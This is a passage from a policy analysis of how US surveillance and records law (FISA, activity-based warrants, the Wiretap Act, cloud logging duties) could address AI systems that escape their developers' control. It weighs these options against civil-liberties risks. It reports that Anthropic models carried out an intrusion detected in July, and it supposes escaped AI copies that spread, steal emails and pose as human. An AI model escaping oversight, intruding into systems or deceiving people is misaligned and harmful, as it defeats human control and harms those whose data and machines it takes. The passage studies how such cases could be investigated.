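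The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 from 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that this followed a security review with Anthropic. According to DW, the company had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that a customer that had sued over the order dropped its case once access returned. The court therefore did not decide whether the order was lawful.

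Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government still has only blunt tools and no standard process for judging such risks. The Center for Data Innovation adds that private letters settled the dispute without producing a public standard, and that companies may now be less open about weaknesses in their models. That would hinder investigators, who depended on companies' voluntary help in July.

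The order controlled who could use a model but gave nobody the power to watch one. It worked because Anthropic was running the models and obeyed, whereas in Case C there would be no company to inform. The episode is still a warning for surveillance law, because officials who thought they faced an urgent danger used what Lieu's office calls an awkward law when they had no better one. If they did the same with FISA, for example by calling a set of AI copies a terrorist "group", they would do it in secret, and no customer would notice and sue.

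### Other ways to change the law

Congress could instead amend the rules on surveillance and records directly. The table sketches four ways to do so, using illustrative wording that does not come from any bill.

| Option | Sketch of the wording | Published advocates | Effect in Case B | Effect in Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new FISA category | "Foreign power" includes an AI system that operates substantially abroad, that no person directs and that threatens national security | None apparent | Little, unless the model spreads abroad | The FISA Court could grant an order without finding a sponsor |
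| Warrants defined by activity | A judge may authorise monitoring of computers that take instructions from a named server, if software on them is doing what would be a felony if an individual did it | None apparent for the United States; British law has a version | Lets agents follow the model before and after they identify it | Covers copies that move within the United States |
| A named lead agency | The FBI leads the investigation of any AI outside its developer's and operator's control, whether or not it suspects a crime | Several for a lead agency, but apparently none for this wording | Avoids arguments over who acts | Keeps the case open when no suspect remains |
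| Duties to keep and share records | Developers keep logs for a year and report escapes within 72 hours, including escapes from tests; cloud providers keep connection and payment records for a year | The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, for the reports | Could identify the model days earlier | Helps trace rented servers but not hijacked home devices |

Adding an AI to FISA's list of foreign powers would solve two problems. The AI would qualify as a foreign power and also as a person, because the Act's definition of a person includes any foreign power. Congress has twice extended FISA to people with no foreign sponsor, once for lone terrorists and once for weapons proliferators. But both House bills borrow an existing definition of artificial intelligence that refers to "human-defined objectives", and a lawyer could argue that it excludes a system pursuing its own goals. The new category should also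 require substantial activity abroad, because otherwise a secret intelligence court could handle an ordinary break-in involving only two American companies.

A warrant defined by activity would be easier to confine to the suspected AI. The FRONTIER Act shows how to write one without a culprit, since part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers conduct that would be theft or extortion "if such conduct is committed by an individual". To be constitutional, the warrant would have to describe its targets precisely enough. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state eavesdropping law partly because it did not require officers to specify the crime or the conversations they wanted. But in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court said that a warrant for a tracking device could describe the object it would go into, the circumstances and the duration, even though agents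 did not know where the object would travel. A warrant for an AI could similarly name a control server. It still would not authorise searches of machines in Germany or Brazil.

Congress could start with a smaller amendment. The Wiretap Act lets the owner of a computer invite officers to intercept a trespasser's messages, but it defines a trespasser as a person. Congress could add "or an automated system that no person directs" to that definition, though this would help only where the owner agrees to the interception.

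Each existing proposal has a different lead agency. Lieu's bill relies on CISA, the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the superintelligence bill would set up a new department. Any of them might be good at regulating developers, but an investigation in Case C would need warrants, informants and foreign police contacts, which the FBI already has. Naming the FBI as the lead agency would require few new resources, but it would not let agents collect anything they can't collect now.

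Among the proposals, record-keeping duties have the best evidence behind them. Anthropic was able to discover its models' April intrusion in July only because it had kept the records of its test runs. A company that deleted such records after a month would have missed it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that could help with hacking. A duty to keep connection records would build on the same idea, but would help only when an AI rents a server.

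### Civil liberties objections

Watching an AI means reading the messages of the people it deals with. Anthropic says that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and many users tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. An order covering all of Fable 5 would expose all of them. Even an escaped copy may carry stolen emails or talk to people who think it is human. Congress could limit orders to copies that no person directs, and require agents to start with connection records and read content only when those are not enough. These limits would protect ordinary users of the developer's service but not the people whose data the escaped copy had taken, so agents would also need strict rules on deleting data they did not need.

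A broad category is also easier to use as a pretext. An administration could describe a critic's automated news service, or a disfavoured company's model, as an AI beyond human control. There is recent evidence that officials can misuse a national security label against an AI company. In February and March 2026, the President and the Secretary of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a separate matter from the June export order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) examined the government's reasons and remarked, "The record is slim." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate".

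The courts took about six months to stop the abuse, and Anthropic could sue only because it knew about the designation. The target of a FISA order normally never finds out, so a new power would need safeguards that do not depend on a complaint. The judge should have to find that the AI has no operator, and a lawyer should argue against every application. The developer should also receive notice unless that would endanger the investigation. These conditions would slow the government down, though an emergency clause could deal with the most urgent cases.

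The FBI's record strengthens the objection. In an April 2022 opinion, the FISA Court described searches of Section 702 data for 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 racial justice protests, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The press reported more than 278,000 improper searches in total. Traditional FISA applications had serious problems too. In 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

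The FBI has since tightened its rules, and the number of searches it reported for Americans' information fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. This improvement came only after years of violations. A better rule for AI surveillance would forbid searching the collected data for named Americans. Investigators following an AI mainly want to know which machines it is using and what it is doing there. If they suspected a particular person of helping it, they could ask a judge for an exception.

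### Whether Congress needs to act

New surveillance powers may be unnecessary because a person or company is nearly always behind an AI. Ordinary FISA orders can target the foreign service in Case A, a subpoena could have obtained OpenAI's logs in July, and nobody has documented Case C. Officials have also asked for powers they turned out not to need. The government apparently never used the lone wolf clause in more than 15 years. On this view, Congress would be taking a definite risk to privacy to prepare for a hypothetical AI.

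This argument is strong against the FISA category, which would be of little use outside Case C. It is much weaker against reporting and record duties, because the delays in July came from detecting and identifying the AI, and those duties would help with both even if a company is always responsible. The argument also depends on investigators finding the responsible company before the evidence is lost.

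Waiting for a documented Case C also carries a risk, because an AI could spread much faster than Congress legislates. Congress took more than three years after the Moussaoui investigation to pass the lone wolf clause, and a population of copies that doubled every eight days would grow more than tenfold in a month. Congress could pass the activity warrant and the trespasser amendment now and give both an expiry date, so that members would have to review how agencies had used them before renewing them. It could put off the FISA category until there is evidence of an AI abroad that those two changes cannot reach.
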